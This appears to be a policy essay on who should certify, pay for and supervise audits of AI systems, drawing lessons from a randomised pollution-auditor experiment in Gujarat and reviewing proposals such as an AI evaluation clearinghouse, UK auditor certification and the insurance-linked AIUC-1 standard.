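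Nobody can yet justify certifying a general-purpose assistant as safe in general. The FDA's discussion paper suggests a possible solution by comparing the evaluation of AI with the way doctors qualify. Examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and skills rather than testing the doctor on every possible patient, and patients accept the result.

Doctors qualify through years of supervised practice as well as exams, with senior doctors watching them treat real patients. Exams are also probably a better guide to a person's ability than to an AI system's, since a student is unlikely to have memorised thousands of past questions word for word. A doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, while a fault in an AI assistant can recur wherever the same version is in use. If regulators borrow from medical training, supervised practice is more valuable to copy than exams. For AI, that means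 shadow deployment followed by a staged release.

The FDA has not adopted any of this. Its paper is not even draft guidance, comments closed on 19 October 2026, and formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington. Meanwhile, a certifier can vouch for narrower claims about a general assistant. For example, it could certify that a named version gave the correct emergency advice in each of 3,000 independently written overdose conversations, and so probably fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such conversations, provided that real users describe overdoses in much the same way.

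## Who should grant the certificate, pay for it and check the certifier

A certificate based on those 3,000 overdose conversations involves four roles: writing the criteria (here, the conversations), assessing the system by running them and marking the answers, paying, and supervising the assessor to make sure the work was really done. One organisation can fill several of these roles, but some combinations are risky. A chatbot's developer, for example, would be tempted to write conversations that its chatbot handles well.

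### Six candidates for the four roles

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Access | Speed | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the system best | None | Complete | Fast | Answers for its own product |
| A private firm it hires | Varies, and nobody has checked | Weak, because the developer can replace it | Whatever the contract allows | Fast | Mainly to its client |
| An accredited firm | An accreditation body has checked it | Also paid by the developer, but has a status to lose | Can refuse a certificate if it sees too little | Slower | Mainly to its client, sometimes to victims |
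| A state agency | Often short of specialists | Independent of the company, less so of politicians | Can have a legal right to it | Usually slow | Often hard to sue |
| An insurer | Good where it has many past claims | Loses money if it is too lenient | Can refuse cover | Fast | Pays claims, up to a limit |
| A non-profit body | Sometimes excellent | Depends on its funders | Whatever the developer allows | Varies | Has little money to pay damages |

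Whoever writes the criteria has to know what a good result looks like. Emergency doctors know this better than a chatbot's developer does, and patients are affected by where the pass mark is set. A public body or a standards committee can bring doctors and patients together, although committees can be slow, as the EU's missed deadlines show.

Access matters most for the assessment itself. A state agency can get access by law, but it has to compete with AI companies for staff. Stein (2024) examined nine audit regimes from a range of industries and found that the right division of work between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry and the audit. An agency seems the better choice for tests that use secret material, such as tests of whether a model helps with weapons. Private firms make more sense for hiring tools and chatbots, which are too numerous for any agency to test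 by itself.

The supervisor should not depend on the assessors for money. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, to accredit independent assessors and monitor them afterwards. A public supervisor also has a conflict of interest, though, because it has to admit a mistake whenever an assessor it approved turns out to be poor.

The developer usually pays because nobody else offers to. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) reports that some respondents to its consultation worried about auditors becoming captured by the companies that hire them. The size of this effect is hard to measure in AI, but economists have measured it in Indian factories.

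### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered yearly environmental audits for plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The safeguards looked strong. Every audit team had four members with relevant degrees, and the board recertified the team every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

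Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system for two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

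1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
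4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports under each system with the colleges' readings.

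| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid from the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at plants they had been assigned to, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

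About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again and found that average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system accounted for part of the gap. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

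The board's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers warn that the colleges might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer. Under both systems, around 30% of the plants filed no audit each year, so better auditors did not solve the problem of companies that don't file.

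Gujarat adopted part of the reform in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which helped fund the study, found that the on-site re-checks were still missing four years later. Officials read the audit reports instead. Without re-checks, a plant can still offer its assigned auditor a bribe with little risk, so the 80% drop in false reports may not have lasted.

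### What carries over to AI

AI audits can easily have the same conflict of interest. Illinois and New York City both let the company choose and pay its auditor, as do the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Qualifications don't guarantee honest audits, since the auditors they studied in Gujarat had degrees and licences and still made up readings. Buyers also have reason to be suspicious of an AI audit that costs less than the staff time it should take.

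AI auditors may start out more honest than Gujarat's did, because a firm with a handful of famous clients has a reputation to protect. That would leave less room for improvement. The researchers accept that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but point out that it did not keep reporting reliable in the United States, citing biased credit ratings before the financial crisis.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors. If only three firms are qualified to audit six AI developers, and one firm is ruled out for a developer because it helped design that developer's controls, the developer has two possible auditors left and can stay on good terms with both. An auditor also needs months to learn how a large developer works. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year.

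Random re-checks are also less likely to catch a dishonest auditor when there are few audits. Suppose an auditor in Gujarat faked one reading at each of 15 plants, the most that one team could audit in a year. If each reading has a 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance that none of the fakes is re-checked is 0.8<sup>15</sup>, or about 3.5%. For an AI auditor who fakes one finding for each of two clients, that chance is 0.8<sup>2</sup>, or 64%. A supervisor of frontier audits should therefore re-check part of every audit, which is feasible because there are so few.

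Deciding what to compare is harder, because two assessors may disagree in good faith about the same AI company, while two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. A bonus for matching the second assessor could therefore teach auditors to guess that person's opinions. A supervisor can avoid this by repeating only checks that have a definite answer, such as how accurately a frozen version of the system answers the original test questions, or whether the applicants in a bias audit were real people. In New York, such a check would have exposed the scores that came from a random number generator.

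The polluters cleaned up because they could lose their electricity after a bad report. An AI developer has less reason to improve its product if a bad audit has no consequences.

### A clearinghouse, a common fund and a non-profit label

The nearest thing in AI to the Gujarat system is the federal clearinghouse proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). It would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary. Fees from companies that opted in would finance the auditors, including new firms trying to enter the market. Private auditors would still do the technical work because, according to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, making them less able to do neutral testing themselves.

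That reasoning also counts against the clearinghouse, which would be under direct government oversight. An administration that wanted lenient audits would only have to influence the office that assigns auditors, instead of many separate auditors. Publishing the assignment method and drawing lots in public would make this harder. Another weakness is that companies can opt out. As with the privacy seals, those with the most to hide have the least reason to accept an auditor they can't choose, unless large customers or the law require it.

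A less ambitious idea is to pool only the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a fund with rules on who qualifies as an independent assessor, such as requiring good internal security and a record of attacking systems to find their faults. An independent manager could run the fund, which would also ease antitrust worries about competitors pooling resources. The Gujarat study offers only limited support for such a fund, because the researchers raised the money for their central fund themselves. If six AI companies supply all of a fund's money, they can jointly threaten to stop paying, even if no single company can dismiss an auditor.

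Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed that the leading AI companies pay for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Companies would volunteer models for testing up to 30 days before release. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* objects that this puts measurement inside the institutions being measured. The body would probably have excellent access and expertise, so it could help find faults before release. But it would be a poor choice for the final verdict, because the only companies it could fail would be the ones funding it.

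In 2024 the Forum on Information and Democracy, an international civil society group, proposed a label run by a non-profit body. A non-profit has no shareholders who profit from each label it grants, but it still needs income. TRUSTe charged the sites it certified, and its seal was misleading even while it was a non-profit. Donations avoid the need to charge applicants, but ties to donors can also draw criticism. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible and has paid for much research on AI risk. Such ties do not make a test result wrong, and publishing the test lets critics check it. A non-profit that grants labels should at least name its funders and publish how many applicants it refuses.

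All these proposals mainly address who pays the auditor and who chooses it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law, which it considers too narrow to have changed much of what employers do. Choosing the city's auditors by lot would not have fixed that, because they would have reported selection rates more honestly only for employers that admitted to using a covered tool. Likewise, if Congress created the clearinghouse, the auditors could be impartial and still assess something unimportant.

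### Why the United Kingdom started with people

The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms from the outset. The UK government compared that option with two others in 2025 and decided to begin with individual auditors. It was worried about quality in a market that already had 524 companies. Some sold certificates of competence in AI assurance, but none of the certificates came from a UKAS-accredited organisation, and buyers could not easily judge their quality. The government also cited research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

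Its options differ in what they vouch for:

| Option | Who or what gets the mark | Main advantage | Why the government held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person | Employers can recognise skilled staff | It chose this, but wanted to define the skills first |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Customers know what they are buying | Slow, costly for small firms, and hard to update as methods improve |
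| Accreditation | A firm | Buyers get a familiar, international mark | Few standards to accredit firms against |

The government's evidence on cost came from cybersecurity, where many firms had given up on a scheme called the Common Criteria because of the price. Products typically take six months to a year to get through the scheme, and an AI model could be out of date by then. The government also thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body for individuals. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) explains that professionalising a field usually means training or certification, and can also include codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are central to the related work on measurement.

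Starting with the auditors makes sense when nobody agrees on the methods, because a well-trained auditor can switch to a better method later. Professional registration may also give auditors a reason to resist clients if a dishonest report could end their careers, but that depends on someone discovering the dishonesty. In Gujarat, the board could strike off auditors, yet they kept inventing readings until the colleges began repeating the measurements.

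In Singapore, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* already offers accreditation to companies that test generative AI applications. Testing these applications is a narrower job than AI assurance as a whole, so it is easier to define what a competent firm should be able to do. The foundation also introduces accredited testers to potential customers, which helps a young market but gives the foundation an interest in having many accredited testers.

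### AIUC-1, a certificate tied to insurance

Insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, and they lost money when its tests were too easy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, is trying to create the same incentive for testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass an audit against its standard, AIUC-1, could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags and anti-lock brakes. Kvist sees this as a third way between regulation, which is hard to get right, and voluntary promises, which companies were already weakening.

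The assessment goes further than an ordinary management-system audit. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against the standard, an accredited auditor must review the agent's working code, settings and logs, and the agent must then be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC updates the standard every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get an insurance policy backed by the certificate, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers what its voice agents do when customers use them.

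AIUC fills most of the roles in AIUC-1 certification. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, notes in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and runs a separate business selling the insurance. AIUC also carries out the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the company seeking certification chooses its auditor. An auditor who is too strict may therefore lose clients to another on AIUC's list, and AIUC itself earns more if more agents pass.

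The insurance should counteract this if whoever grants the certificate also bears the losses, so a buyer should ask who pays the claims. If AIUC sold policies but passed nearly all the risk to other insurers, a lenient certificate would cost it little. Those insurers could then act as a check, but only if they looked at the audits themselves.

An insurer's incentive to demand safety measures also depends on how much its policy covers. Suppose a policy pays up to $10 million and an AI agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10,000. The insurer would have no financial reason to demand a $100,000 safety measure that removed the risk, even though society would gain ten times what the measure cost. For a common error that costs customers $5,000 each time, the insurer bears the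 full cost, so its incentive is about right.

An insurer also cares only about harm that leads to claims. A job applicant who never learns why they were rejected will not file one, and the insurers behind UL did not stop asbestos. Insurers have only a short history of claims involving AI agents, unlike the very large number of accidents a car insurer can use to set a discount for airbags, so for now the price of a policy probably reflects an underwriter's guess more than how safe the agent is.

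### The auditors' case for accredited auditors

Audit firms want rules on who may audit AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord leaves open who is qualified to audit AI systems, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai calls for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

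The article discloses that Schellman, the firm Desai runs, sells accredited AI audits. Schellman also describes itself as the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1 and the first ISO/IEC 42001 certification body accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation body. A rule that favoured accredited auditors would help it against unaccredited competitors. A-LIGN, the certification body that audited Automation Anywhere, is in a similar position. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from A-LIGN published by Federal News Network, argues that a credible market also protects auditors who work properly from competitors who undercut them.

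Gujarat supports that argument, since an honest auditor there could not have matched a price below the cost of taking the readings. Desai is also right that the work needs both people who can test models and people who can examine internal controls. But the reforms on Desai's list would still let the developer choose and pay its auditor, so they would remove incompetent competitors but not the pressure to please the client. A rule that recognised technical specialists as well as accredited firms, and had someone other than the developer choose between them, would serve the public better than one that only restricted who could audit.

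### Who checks the checker?

If an accreditation body checks the auditor, someone has to check the accreditation body, and any authority above that would need checking too. In practice, several imperfect checks overlap and catch different problems.

| Check | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Untrained staff, missing procedures | A false finding in an audit that the accreditor did not examine |
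| Peer review between accreditors | An accreditor that skips its own procedures | Weaknesses that all accreditors share |
| Repeat checks | Invented or careless measurements | Badly chosen criteria, because the second assessor uses them too |
| Published reports | Gaps, odd figures, differences between auditors | Whatever the company redacted or the auditor never saw |
| Legal liability | Carelessness that harmed someone who can prove it | Harm that nobody notices |

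Accreditation and peer review mostly examine how an organisation works. They share a weakness with ISO/IEC 42001, since an auditor can have excellent procedures on file and still record a false number. The people involved also know each other. UKAS formed a consortium on AI with the TIC Council, the trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies. IAF, the international accreditors' forum, joined later. Accreditors probably need such contacts to learn about AI, but UKAS must also be willing to suspend the kind of companies its partner represents. Peer review has a similar problem when accreditors expect the colleague they examine this year to examine them later.

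Repeat checks are the only one of the five with experimental support, and the experiment tested them as part of a package of reforms. They don't need a higher authority, only competent checkers with no reason to please the plant, such as the Gujarat colleges. In AI, the obstacle is that developers do not want another outsider handling their models and data. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted a secure computing environment for evaluations, which the UK government points to as a possible solution. A second assessor could use something like it to repeat a test without taking a copy of the model.

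Publishing reports lets outsiders do some of the checking, as researchers did with New York's bias audits. This works best when reports include numbers in a common format. If a report's only finding is "substantially complied", readers have almost nothing to check.

Auditors become liable only after harm has occurred, and a ruling can take years. French courts took until 2021 to find TÜV Rheinland negligent over implants whose fraud had come to light in 2010. The prospect of paying damages can still make auditors more careful, although very large damages might drive careful firms out of a market that has too few of them. A legislature could reduce this risk by capping damages for honest mistakes and leaving them unlimited for auditors who invent results or hide a conflict of interest. NTIA suggests that independent evaluation may require holding some people liable and protecting others from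 liability, with auditors as a possible example of the first group and researchers of the second. Buyers rely on the assurance an auditor sells them. A researcher who tests a chatbot uninvited and publishes its dangerous answers to questions about overdoses sells no such assurance, and may be the first to show that the certificate was wrong.
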